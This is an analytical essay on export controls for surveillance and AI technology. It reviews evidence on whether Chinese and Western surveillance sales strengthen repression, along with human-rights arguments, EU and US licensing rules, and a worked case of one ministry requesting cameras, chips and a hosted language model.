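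Companies use the language of democracy more freely than licensing officials do. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions where it doesn't offer its services, such as China. It explained that businesses controlled by authoritarian states may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence agencies, and said it wanted AI to advance democratic interests. The rule makes more sense as a test of rivalry, or of whether a hostile government could compel the customer, than as the test of regime type it sounds like, and a company could reasonably defend it on those grounds. Anthropic offers its services in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in its funding round that same month.

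OpenAI's practice is further from what it says. In May 2025 it announced a programme to help countries build AI on democratic lines, and its listed principles included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The first partner it announced was the UAE, where citizens cannot choose their rulers. OpenAI could answer that engagement may spread good habits, or that the Emiratis would otherwise have bought Chinese systems. It has not published a test for which governments it would refuse on democratic grounds.

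Some company rules shut out democracies. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives no rights to individuals or companies based in the European Union, though anyone else may download the model's weights. A Spanish university therefore had less right to run the model than one in Belarus. Meta was in a long dispute with European regulators at the time.

The clearest case of access being decided by conduct involved Microsoft. In September 2025, it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel, a democracy allied with the United States. It could act on the unit's conduct partly because journalists had uncovered it. Microsoft said it had checked the report against its own business records, without looking at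 the content of the customer's data.

Most providers know even less about their customers than Microsoft knew about this one. Anthropic's ban on Chinese ownership probably works well for a large company with a signed contract and public shareholders. It is harder to apply to a shell company in Singapore or to someone who buys access through a reseller. When the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners in June 2026, the company had to turn everyone away because it could not quickly tell who was foreign.

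## Whether surveillance exports strengthen repression

Officials who block sales of face-recognition systems to foreign police usually assume that the systems would make repression worse. This assumption combines three claims: that repressive states buy more surveillance AI than other states, that they buy it from China in particular, and that having it makes them more repressive. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a police force that already beats protesters may install cameras and behave much as before, in which case blocking the sale would cost the seller money without protecting anyone.

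### How researchers count the sales

Customs statistics have no category for surveillance AI, so researchers count news reports and company announcements. Much of their data comes from an index by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*. Feldstein (2019) searched public sources on 176 countries and found that at least 75 were using AI for surveillance. Of these, 64 used face recognition, 56 used "smart city" or "safe city" platforms, which connect cameras to a command centre, and 52 used smart policing software. Chinese companies had supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, had supplied at least 50.

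Feldstein's index records whether a country has an AI surveillance system, but not how many people the system watches or whether its use is lawful. He compiled it with one full-time researcher and some volunteers, and he warned that Huawei may have a reason to advertise its sales while other companies hide theirs. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, published by IPVM, which covers the video surveillance industry, objected that the index understated how much more heavily China uses these systems than Western democracies do and misidentified the main suppliers in some countries. Feldstein revised parts of his work in response.

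*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) compiles a dataset of surveillance AI deals, starting from Feldstein's bibliography. The economists used software to extract the seller, buyer and year from each of the bibliography's 1,300 sources, and research assistants checked the results. Only 313 sources described a sale. The economists then searched the websites of every company in Feldstein's index, and news about those companies, which raised the total to 1,377 deals. To catch companies Feldstein might have missed, they repeated the search for surveillance AI firms in a financial database that lists 2,878 of them. The final dataset contains 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones.

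Chinese companies made 250 of these deals and American companies 215, together only 28 per cent of the total. Ünver and Feldstein (2023) argue that focusing on China and the United States gives an incomplete picture of how countries acquire AI, and the count supports them. For smart-city systems, Germany is second to China, with 124 deals to China's 158.

Beraja and colleagues count announced deals and know the price of only about 5 per cent of them, so a trial in one town counts as much as a national network. The count also misses unannounced deals, and American companies may be reluctant to publicise sales to dictators. The economists point out that American firms do publicise some such sales, for example to Kuwait, and they got similar results when they compared China with the rest of the world excluding the United States. That comparison addresses the problem of unannounced American sales,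 but not of Chinese contracts that the parties agreed to keep secret.

### Whether repressive states buy more, and buy it from China

In Feldstein's index, 51 per cent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 per cent of closed autocracies and 41 per cent of the countries in between. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2022) still described entrenched autocracies as eager users, but observed that countries with more open political systems were adopting the same tools.

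Beraja and colleagues also found that mature democracies bought more, averaging 18 deals each against 8.5 for other countries. Because rich countries buy more of most things, the economists controlled for national income and distance and compared surveillance AI with other advanced products. They counted countries with a Polity score of 7 or more as mature democracies and grouped the rest as "autocracies and weak democracies", so their results can't show how dictatorships differ from weak democracies.

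At similar incomes, the less democratic countries bought surveillance AI about as often as the mature democracies, but bought other advanced products less often. They were 0.5 percentage points less likely to buy surveillance AI from any given exporter and 3.8 points less likely to buy other advanced products. The 3.3-point difference supports the claim that repressive states buy more surveillance AI only relative to their other purchases.

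There is better evidence that less democratic countries favour Chinese suppliers. Compared with its sales of other advanced products, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a less democratic country than to a mature democracy, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 42. American sales showed no such tendency. Chinese aid didn't explain the pattern, since countries that received more of it were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI.

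Why buyers turn to China is less clear. Chinese products may be cheaper, or they may be designed for political control, since their makers developed them partly for Chinese police forces. American companies may also be staying away. Of the 23 in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google have announced restrictions since 2018. But Chinese sales already leaned towards less democratic states before 2018, though less strongly, and American companies at that time sold disproportionately to mature democracies. This preference disappears over the whole period to 2021, so American companies probably found new customers among less democratic states while a few of them were announcing restrictions.

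Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events automatically extracted from world news. When unrest in a less democratic country rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. The economists found no such increase in the years before or after, in mature democracies, or in purchases of American AI or other advanced Chinese products. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which suggests that governments were preparing for a crackdown.

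This finding is weaker than it looks. In the simplest version of the calculation, the margin of error includes zero. The measure of unrest covers demands, disapproval and investigations as well as protests and violence, so a political scandal can raise it. Yearly figures also can't show whether a government signed the contract before or after protests began.

### What Western companies sold

Foreign companies helped China build its surveillance state. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation, reported that American companies sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police forces, government bodies and surveillance companies over a quarter of a century. The reporters drew on leaked emails, confidential government documents, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews.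 Firms from Germany, Japan and South Korea also sold to China, but American firms were by far the biggest suppliers.

According to documents, IBM worked in 2009 with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the Golden Shield, a national police system for monitoring people and censoring the internet. One Huadi blueprint listed "Consolidate Communist Party rule" among its aims. In 2019 Dell promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" on its Chinese social media account. Until August 2025 the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher advertised DNA kits to Chinese police as suited to minorities "like Uyghurs and Tibetans". Nvidia and Intel helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until the United States imposed sanctions.

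Most of the companies that replied said they had complied with the law. IBM called any past dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions". It said it had barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015 and had ended its relationship with Huadi in 2019. Nvidia said it doesn't work with the police in China. The Xinjiang government said it uses the technology against terrorism and crime, and that Western countries use it too.

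The investigation is strong evidence of what companies sold and how they pitched it, but weaker evidence of what would have happened if they had refused to sell. Valentin Weber, a researcher who studied the Chinese police's use of American technology, told the Associated Press that China's own capability had been "close to zero", which suggests that a joint refusal in the 2000s would at least have caused delay. The same refusal would achieve less today, because American sales slowed considerably from 2019 and Chinese companies have since built on the American systems and replaced some of them.

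European and Israeli companies have also sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. In 2007 the French company Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's Libya a system for monitoring internet traffic, and in 2021 French judges placed the company under formal investigation for complicity in torture. Emails leaked in 2015 showed that the Italian company Hacking Team had sold spyware to Sudan and Ethiopia. In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (2023), Feldstein and Brian Kot counted at least 74 governments that had bought commercial spyware or tools for extracting data from phones since 2011. They found that 44 of these governments were autocracies and that Israel was the leading exporter.

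So an exporter's form of government has been a poor predictor of whom its companies will sell to. The evidence also makes the count of Chinese deals harder to interpret. If an African police force received a Chinese camera with an American chip, the data would record a Chinese export, although both countries had supplied the system.

### Whether the systems make governments more repressive

Huawei's Safe City projects are the best-known case of surveillance exports. The company began marketing them abroad in 2010, and by 2019 it had installed them in 700 cities across more than 100 countries, according to figures that Carter and Carter (2025) cite in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*. ZTE, a smaller Chinese competitor, had installed similar systems in 160 cities.

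Uganda is the example critics mention most. In 2015 President Yoweri Museveni formally received a Huawei system with 20 cameras at 10 points in the capital, Kampala. By 2018 his security services were tracking Bobi Wine, a musician who had become his leading opponent. Huawei engineers who shared an office with the police reportedly helped them intercept his encrypted messages. Huawei denied this. In 2019 the security forces ordered a $126 million face-recognition system.

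Most of the reported harm to Wine came from spyware on his phone and from the engineers, so a licensing officer who examined only the 20 cameras would have missed it. Museveni's government had given itself the power to monitor private communications in 2010, before the system arrived, so the case doesn't show whether Huawei made Uganda more repressive or only gave the government better tools.

"AI-tocracy" (Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that local authorities in China bought more face-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This is evidence that the technology can help a government control its population, at least if it has a large and well-organised police force. Some foreign buyers lack such a force, and Feldstein has documented governments that struggled to use the surveillance tools they bought.

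#### Elections in the buyer's country

Beraja and colleagues compared the quality of elections in other countries in 2005–2007 with their quality at the end of the following decade. Among 46 less democratic countries, election quality fell more in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. Mature democracies that bought it saw no such decline. The economists think the purchases and the decline both probably resulted from governments' efforts to tighten political control, and they don't claim that one caused the other.

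They also found that only 1 of the 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter buyers. This difference depends on just six countries. If the six transitions had been distributed at random among all 44 countries, the heavier buyers would have had one or none about 11 per cent of the time.

The same calculation for purchases of American AI gives a slightly larger decline in elections, although the margin of error includes zero. A government that wants control could apparently buy from either country.

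#### Huawei and digital repression

Carter and Carter tried to isolate the effect of the technology. They used a database of Chinese development finance that records 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. The database doesn't cover other Chinese technology companies in the same way, but Huawei often builds their products into its own systems. For each country, they looked at four V-Dem expert ratings: internet filtering, internet shutdowns, monitoring of social media, and arrests for online content.

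Nobody can observe what a Huawei customer would have done without Huawei, so Carter and Carter estimated it using a generalised synthetic control. Simply comparing customers with other countries would be misleading, because the customers were poorer and more populous and already received more Chinese aid. The researchers first work out the trends, such as a general rise in filtering, shared by countries with the same type of regime that received nothing from Huawei. They then use at least five years of each customer's record before its first contract to measure how strongly it followed those trends. Finally, they project the customer's path forward and subtract the projection from what actually happened.

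The effect in country *i* and year *t* is *Y*ᵢₜ − (*δX*ᵢₜ + *λ*ᵢ*f*ₜ), where *Y* is the country's actual score, *X* stands for measured conditions such as income and protests, *f* for the shared trends, and *λ* for how strongly the country follows them. Suppose that measured conditions stay the same and that a country's filtering score has always moved twice as far as the shared trend. If the trend rises by 0.1 after the contract, the method predicts that the score will rise by 0.2. If the score rises by 0.7, the estimated effect of the Huawei contract is the remaining 0.5.

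In autocracies, Huawei projects raised all four kinds of digital repression. Carter and Carter measure the increases as a share of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy. On V-Dem's filtering scale, the average autocracy scores 0.94, about the same as Uganda in 2021, and the average democracy scores −1.28, about the same as Canada or France, so the gap is 2.22 points. Filtering, shutdowns and monitoring rose by 20 to 25 per cent of the gap, which for filtering is about half a point, and arrests rose by about 10 per cent. The effects took a year or two to appear and mostly held steady or grew. Ten years after the projects began, the effect on shutdowns had reached about 35 per cent of the gap.

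In democracies, the changes were about 3 per cent of the gap. Filtering and monitoring may have risen slightly, while shutdowns and arrests fell slightly.

Carter and Carter found that Chinese aid, weapons and loans had no similar effect on V-Dem's ratings, which suggests that the experts who rate countries don't simply assume repression is worse wherever they see Chinese companies. Growth in internet access, broadband and telephone lines didn't have that effect either, so expanding the internet doesn't seem to explain the increase in online repression. Freedom House's ratings, which cover fewer countries and years, gave much the same results as V-Dem's.

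The finding about unrest raises a harder objection. A ruler who has decided to crack down may order new equipment, pass a censorship law and start arresting bloggers in the same year. The synthetic control estimate would then include the whole change in Huawei's effect, because the country's earlier record contains no sign of the decision. Carter and Carter allow for protests, coups and elections, which helps, but a ruler's intentions don't appear in any dataset. Their two-year delay is some evidence that the equipment itself contributed, since a ruler can arrest people at once but needs time to install a network.

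They describe their estimates as a lower bound because secret contracts would put some real customers into the comparison group. Huawei's contracts often require secrecy, as one for a Safe City in Mauritius did. But crackdowns that would have happened anyway would push the estimates up, and nobody knows which error is larger. The sample is also small. Only 40 countries received a project worth at least $250,000 and only 19 received one worth at least $10 million, and these are split between autocracies and democracies.

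### Why researchers disagree

Hamid Akın Ünver and Arhan Ertan doubt that China is a special case. Their *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* found that both the United States and China exported AI to authoritarian and democratic countries alike. In later work covering 2010 to 2020, they found no general link between buying Chinese AI or other high technology and democratic decline. Where buyers of Chinese AI did become more autocratic, buyers of American AI did too. The clearer difference was in the buyers' wealth. Chinese exports went mainly to poorer countries and American high technology to richer ones.

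Their results conflict less with those of Beraja and colleagues than the titles suggest. Both teams saw declines in democracy among buyers of American AI, but neither can show that the purchases caused them, because many countries became less democratic in those years whatever they bought. The two studies also aren't fully independent. Both relied on Feldstein's index, so if he misidentified a supplier, the error could affect both results.

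They disagree about regime type largely because they made different comparisons. Ünver and Ertan asked where the exports went. Beraja and colleagues asked whether China's sales of surveillance AI were more skewed towards less democratic countries than its sales of other advanced products. China can sell to every kind of regime and still show that skew, and it split its deals almost equally between mature democracies and other countries.

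Carter and Carter found that, leaving out Indonesia, by far the largest customer, nearly 70 per cent of Huawei's projects by value went to autocracies. But a country's regime type didn't predict how much it received from Huawei once they controlled for population, income and Chinese aid. The table compares their work with that of Beraja and colleagues.

| | Beraja and colleagues | Carter and Carter |
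|---|---|---|
| Sales counted | Announced deals for face recognition and related systems, from any country | Huawei projects, 90 per cent of them telecommunications by value |
| Years | 2008–2021 | 2000–2017 |
| Less democratic countries | Polity score below 7 | V-Dem electoral index below 0.42 |
| Does regime type predict sales? | Yes for China, no for the United States | No, after allowing for population, income and aid |
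| Outcome measured | Quality of elections | Repression online |
| Result in less democratic countries | Decline, not claimed as an effect of the purchases | Rise, claimed as a plausible effect of the projects |
| Result in democracies | No decline | No consistent change |

The findings probably differ mostly because the studies examine different products. Every country needs telephone networks, and a poor one has good reason to buy from Huawei, whose equipment can be 30 per cent cheaper than its competitors'. Face recognition is optional, and governments that fear protests want it more. Both findings can be true if regime type affects who buys cameras but not who buys networks. The studies' different definitions of democracy also matter. Many countries with Polity scores of 5 or 6 would count as democracies for Carter and Carter but belong to the less democratic group for Beraja and colleagues.

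Carter and Carter call Huawei's effect distinctive, but they compared its projects with other Chinese transfers and the general growth of networks, not with equipment from Ericsson, Nokia or Cisco. Their evidence shows that Huawei equipment was associated with more repression in autocracies, but not that European or American equipment would have been safer. Testing that would require comparing similar systems from different suppliers in similar countries, and nobody has published such a comparison on this scale.

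### What this means for judging buyers

The estimated effect on filtering, shutdowns and monitoring was about seven times larger in autocracies than in democracies. For an official choosing a test, this is the most useful result, and it is the best quantitative support for the regime-type test. It supports applying that test to buyers, but gives no reason to trust sellers because they come from a democracy.

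Carter and Carter found that an active civil society, the rule of law and free media all seemed to protect people in democracies from digital repression. In Costa Rica, Huawei's fourth-largest customer, the president set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data, then disbanded it after prosecutors raided his offices. In Zambia, which also held competitive elections, the security forces reportedly used Huawei's help to track and arrest journalists. Carter and Carter call their results for democracies preliminary, because digital repression did increase where these protections were weak. These findings are a further reason to give more weight to a country's courts and press than to its regime class.

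The regime-type test works badly for telephone networks, because refusing all telecommunications equipment to autocracies would cut off people who need it for work, banking and medical advice. Carter and Carter can't tell which contracts did the damage, and some involved training for university students. Huawei's networks often include devices that inspect internet traffic and can block it. Researchers have documented such devices in 72 countries, and censors have used them in at least 18. An official would need to see what each contract contains. She could then approve the network but refuse the devices, the link to a police command centre or the engineers seconded to the security services.

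The conduct test benefits most from the findings about timing. If governments buy surveillance systems when they face protests, an application that arrives during a wave of arrests should get closer review than the same application a year earlier. BIS already counts civil disorder at the destination against sales of crime-control equipment. But unrest is a crude signal. Citizens who protest are often exercising a right, and an official who counted protest against a country could penalize governments that tolerate it. She should look at how the government responds. In a closed state she may not learn of unrest at all, and some rulers will place their orders when there are no protests.

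Because the effects appear after a delay, a conduct test that looks only at the buyer's past can miss them. A buyer can have a clean record at the time of sale, start filtering the internet two years later, and continue the repression for a decade. A condition that ends when the equipment arrives would cover almost none of this. Software updates, maintenance and cloud services give a seller some power after delivery, but only if somebody checks how the customer is using the system.

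Feldstein thought in 2019 that the quality of governance mattered most to whether a state would misuse surveillance, including whether it already had a pattern of human-rights violations and whether independent institutions could hold it to account. That judgement is sensible and combines the two tests, but his index couldn't confirm it because the index doesn't record misuse. None of the later studies has compared autocracies with and without a record of abuse to see whether that record predicts how a government uses new equipment. An official who refuses a sale because of a police force's record may well be right, but has less statistical evidence for the decision than one who refuses because the country has no free courts or press.

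## Refusing surveillance exports on human-rights grounds

An official can have good reason to refuse a surveillance sale without proving that it would make a whole country more repressive. If a police force already tortures journalists, she only needs to know that the software would help the police find more journalists to torture. A seller who knowingly supplies the means of abuse shares responsibility for it, although the people who carry it out are more to blame.

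### The complicity argument

Philosophers have developed the human-rights case against exports mostly by discussing weapons. Christensen's *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* (2015) begins with everyone's right to physical safety. This right justifies some arms trade, because governments need weapons to protect their people and some can't make their own. It also forbids states to deprive anyone of safety, including foreigners. Christensen argues that arming a regime that kills or injures its own citizens facilitates those crimes and makes the exporting state complicit in them. Christensen concludes that states must refuse such sales and stop their companies from making them.

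Police forces need some surveillance equipment to protect people, so a ban on all sales would be wrong. The case for refusing a sale is weaker for cameras than for rifles, because a camera doesn't injure anybody and threatens safety only if someone acts on what it records. The case is strongest when the police have a record of detaining or torturing people they identify. If they only watch, a critic of the sale has to appeal to a right to privacy, which most people think a government may limit more readily than the right not to be tortured. A camera also has more innocent uses than a rifle, so more depends on what the seller knows about the buyer.

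Christensen describes four ways in which arms sales contribute to oppression. Three also apply to surveillance exports, which give the police tools, strengthen the state against its opponents, and show the regime that foreigners will do business with it however it behaves. The fourth, that weapons help a regime keep out foreigners who might intervene to protect its victims, hardly applies to cameras.

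Governments often defend these sales by saying that the buyer helps them fight terrorism. Christensen replies that a state must use permissible means to protect its citizens, just as a driver who is late for a friend's wedding still may not run red lights. The seller would also have to show that the sale makes its citizens safer, that they would otherwise lack adequate protection, and that no acceptable alternative exists.

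Another common defence is that if one country refuses, another will sell. Christensen answers that an extra seller lowers the price, so the regime can buy more, and may offer better products than its rivals. A government that sells also gives up any chance of persuading others to stop. The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified* makes this point about British tear gas in Hong Kong, arguing that Britain could have asked the United States not to supply it either, instead of using American sales as an excuse.

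Refusing an export can delay surveillance even when a rival is likely to step in. If a tracking system would serve the police for ten years, and a rival has a 90 per cent chance of supplying an equivalent a year later, refusing prevents an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years of use, nearly a fifth of the total. These numbers are illustrative, and for ordinary cameras, which companies in dozens of countries sell, the delay might be a few weeks.

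If a rival would deliver the same system at once, a refusal protects nobody. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen argues that the sale can still wrong the victims, because by selling, the exporter tells them that their interests don't matter. Even if the exporter privately intends to sell only when refusing would change nothing, the victims still see it hand over the tools. Offers make this worse, because a regime buys the same weapons from only one state but can receive offers from many at once, and each offer is a further insult.

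This is a weaker reason for a legal ban, because an insult harms people much less than the secret police do. An official might reasonably accept the insult if selling with enforceable conditions would leave the victims safer than a rival's unconditional sale. That depends on whether the seller could and would withdraw the product later. A seller can't control a rifle after delivery, but many surveillance systems need updates, engineers or cloud storage. Sellers who provide this support contribute to any abuse for years, but they can also withdraw it.

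### What the international lists cover

Governments have put some of this reasoning into export law, beginning with equipment that has few uses besides spying. They introduced controls in 2012 on systems that intercept mobile phone traffic, after the Libyan government had used interception tools. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added entries to their export control list for intrusion software, which secretly takes over a phone or computer, and for systems that monitor internet traffic.

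The intrusion entry covers the systems that create, deliver and control spyware, but not the spyware itself. The internet entry covers only equipment that works on a national-scale network, extracts and indexes what people send, searches it by details such as a name or email address, and also maps a person's contacts. A product that blocks opposition websites without mapping contacts can therefore fall outside the entry.

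These entries are still in force, but each member applies them through its own law. The United States dropped its first draft of the intrusion controls after security companies protested in 2015 that it would hamper their work, and a revised version took effect only in March 2022. New entries are unlikely while members need Russia's consent. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in October 2024 that political divisions were an obstacle to listing services that trick phone networks into revealing a user's location. It also said that the lists cover only what it calls "single-use" tools, made for police and intelligence agencies. Governments have avoided listing products with many civilian uses for fear of disrupting the trade in ordinary cybersecurity tools.

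### The European catch-all

The EU tried to fill this gap with its Dual-Use Regulation 2021/821, which took effect on 9 September 2021 (Digital Watch, *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force*, 2021). Article 5 can require a licence for cyber-surveillance items that are not on any control list if they are or may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war.

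Under the regulation, a cyber-surveillance item is a dual-use product "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by watching, gathering or examining data in computer or communications systems. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) interpret this narrowly to mean that covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the design, although the product may have other uses. Surveillance is covert when people can't reasonably expect it. The definition excludes cameras that film people in public places and covers face recognition only in some circumstances.

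An exporter needs a licence if a national authority tells it so. An exporter that learns of an intended abuse must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. An exporter is "aware" of an abuse only if it has positive knowledge of it, not if the abuse is merely possible, but exporters must investigate. The Council lists warning signs, such as marketing that mentions covert surveillance, evidence that someone has misused a similar product, and a buyer with close ties to a government that has a record of repression. It wants exporters to consider both the buyer and the general state of human rights in the buyer's country.

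This knowledge standard is lenient because an interior ministry is unlikely to tell its supplier that it plans to track journalists. Under the American rules on chips for data centres, a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if its customer refuses to identify its tenants. European exporters of surveillance tools face no such presumption. Presuming that they know of a prohibited use when a customer answers evasively would probably prevent more abuse than a longer list of controlled products.

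SIPRI found that authorities had made little use of the catch-all, probably because exporters didn't know how to apply it. Companies had asked for worked examples, but the Council's guidelines contain none. SIPRI also pointed out that the guidelines take their account of repression from the EU's rules on arms, which don't cover a buyer's past use of surveillance tools. The catch-all is still law, and the regulation requires the European Commission to evaluate it. Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* notes that, even in its present form, the catch-all reaches further than American law, which controls only the surveillance items on the shared international lists.

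### Naming the abuser

The United States relies more on naming particular organisations. In October 2019 BIS added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List for their part in the mass detention and surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in the region and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

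An American company needs a licence to supply any of them, and BIS refuses most applications by default. The listing restricts what Hikvision can buy but does not forbid it from selling cameras to a police force in Africa. At first the listing also covered only the organisations that BIS named, so in March 2023 BIS added five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang separately. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended it within two months because of trade talks with China. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the rule would take effect on 10 November 2026 unless Washington delayed it again.

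In November 2021 BIS added two Israeli spyware companies, NSO Group and Candiru, to its export blacklist, with a presumption that licence applications would be denied, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). BIS found that foreign governments had used the companies' products against journalists, activists and embassy staff. Israel has an elected government and is a close US ally, and its defence ministry had licensed NSO's exports, so a test based on regime type or alignment would not have produced this listing. The listing hurt NSO, and that month the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default.

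NSO and the companies that BIS listed in 2019 were still on the Entity List at the end of 2025, and Miller & Chevalier found no removals in the first half of 2026. But a company can get off the list. BIS added Sandvine, a network equipment company, in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products to censor the internet and target dissidents. It removed Sandvine that October, after the company had stopped operating in 32 countries that BIS described as non-democratic and begun leaving 24 others that it described the same way. Sandvine was listed for its conduct, but it got off the list partly by choosing customers according to their countries' type of government.

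The Treasury Department, which keeps a separate sanctions list, sanctioned seven people in 2024 for links to Intellexa, a group of companies that sells the Predator spyware. It removed three of them in December 2025. An American official said the three had shown that they had cut ties with the group, according to Newsmax's *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025). A conduct test should let offenders off the list for doing this, but the Treasury didn't publish the evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the three had done it.

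Diplomacy also affects who is on the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved more than 100 additions, but the Trump administration was holding them back to avoid friction with Beijing. These weren't specifically human-rights cases, but listings based on human-rights abuses are subject to the same political pressures.

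The 2020 policy lets BIS weigh human rights when it reviews licence applications for any controlled item. It created no new licence requirements, so it does not affect products that companies can export without a licence.

### The code of conduct and the American proposals

At the second Summit for Democracy, in March 2023, the United States and 23 other governments published a code of conduct on export controls and human rights. They promised to consider human rights when they review exports, share information about risks, and consult companies, researchers and campaigners. The code is voluntary, lists no products and has no body to monitor compliance. The founding governments did not include Israel, the leading exporter of spyware, or Italy, where Hacking Team was based.

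BIS went further in July 2024 with two proposals in the Federal Register (2024). One, described earlier, would add face-recognition systems to its control list. The other would require a licence for any listed item going to a "foreign-security end user" in a country that is under an American arms embargo or that the US government considers a sponsor of terrorism. The term covers police forces, prisons, labour camps and private contractors that do similar work, such as data centres that analyse genetic records. It excludes ambulance, fire and rescue services. BIS would presume denial if it found an unacceptable risk of human-rights abuse. It expected the proposals to lead to fewer than 200 licence applications.

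The second proposal selects countries poorly for its purpose. Uganda is under no American arms embargo, so the proposal would not have covered the security services that tracked Bobi Wine. BIS took Cambodia off its list of embargoed countries in February 2026, after the State Department ended the embargo, although Freedom House rates the country Not Free. Applying a conduct test to police forces would require a list based on how those forces behave.

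Neither proposal is law. FR Tracker (2024) still listed them as a proposed rule in February 2026, and Miller & Chevalier's account of BIS's rules through June mentions no final version.

### Three requests from one ministry

A hypothetical case shows how these rules work together. An autocracy is under no arms embargo, and its police arrest journalists without the courts stopping them. Its interior ministry asks foreign companies for 2,000 street cameras with software that matches faces against a watchlist. It also asks for 750 Nvidia H100 chips for a national data centre, and for access to a language model, running on servers abroad, that can sort and summarise intercepted messages.

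| | Cameras and matching software | 750 H100 chips | Hosted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar surveillance entries | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU catch-all | Cameras not covered; software arguable | Not covered | Not covered unless the seller adapts the model for covert surveillance |
| US rules today | Usually no licence | Licence in some countries, because of the chips' power | No licence, because nothing ships |
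| US proposals of 2024 | Licence for the matching system | No change for this country | Covered only if BIS lists the ministry |
| What the seller can see later | Watchlists and logs, if the contract allows | Where the chips are | Every request, unless the contract forbids it |

#### The cameras

Today an American company needs a licence to sell this ministry fingerprint equipment, but usually not to sell it a system that recognises faces in a crowd. The proposal on face recognition would have required a licence for such systems too.

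In Europe the decision depends on whether the surveillance is "covert". A company could argue that everybody can see the cameras, but an official could reply that pedestrians don't know a computer is comparing them with a list of journalists. The Council's guidelines support the official. Under them, surveillance in a public place can be covert if someone processes the images for purposes that people don't know about, and a complete system of cameras and AI might qualify even if the cameras alone don't. The official would still have to show that the system was designed mainly for covert surveillance. SIPRI found it hard to see how a system that uses visible cameras could meet that condition.

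The covertness condition makes little sense for face recognition. BIS concluded in 2024 that there was no longer any effective difference between systems that need a person's cooperation and those that work secretly. People who know about the cameras still can't easily hide their faces, and a ministry that wants to frighten protesters may prefer them to know.

An end-use check can help. Before the sale, an official can ask who compiles the watchlist, who can add names, and how long the system keeps images of people not on it. Afterwards, an inspector can check the answers against the watchlist and the search logs. The ministry could keep a second watchlist, but hiding it would take some effort and the cooperation of several people.

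#### The chips

The chips are general-purpose hardware, not specially designed for spying, so the European catch-all doesn't apply to them. The US and EU both list them because their computing power matters militarily. American officials would therefore consider the ministry's treatment of journalists only if US chip restrictions required a licence for that country. Because of the EU listing, a European company would need a licence to export the same chips to most destinations, and officials would have to consider human rights.

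A chip sale can miss this review. In July 2026 BIS gave the government of the United Arab Emirates access to certain advanced computing items without individual licences, according to National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026). BIS cited the country's defence partnership and its promises to protect American technology. The Emirati interior ministry appears to be part of that government. If so, it could buy qualifying chips without any American official asking what its police do.

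Controls based on military power can also miss clusters that are small for training a leading model but big enough for repression. The ministry's 750 H100s, about the size at which American controls on rented computing begin, could process some 65 billion tokens a day at the speed assumed earlier for medical consultations. If a country's 20 million people each sent 50 messages a day of about 30 tokens, they would produce 30 billion tokens a day. The cluster could process every message and have more than half its capacity left. The true figure depends on the model, and reading a message well may take several passes.

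End-use checks help least with the chips. An inspector can count them but can't tell from the racks whether they are processing tax returns or private messages, and the ministry can change the software after the inspection. The inspector would learn more by tracing where the data comes from. The cluster can only process messages that someone has intercepted, and interception equipment is on the international export-control lists. An official who worries about the chips should therefore closely examine any request for interception equipment from the same ministry and tell counterparts in other countries about it.

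#### The hosted model

The ministry would use the hosted model to analyse data from telecommunication systems, which closely fits half of the European definition. But the developer built the model to answer all sorts of questions, so it wasn't designed mainly for covert surveillance. That would be harder to argue if the developer adapted the model to find dissidents in intercepted messages. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether the developer had exported anything, since the software would stay on its own servers.

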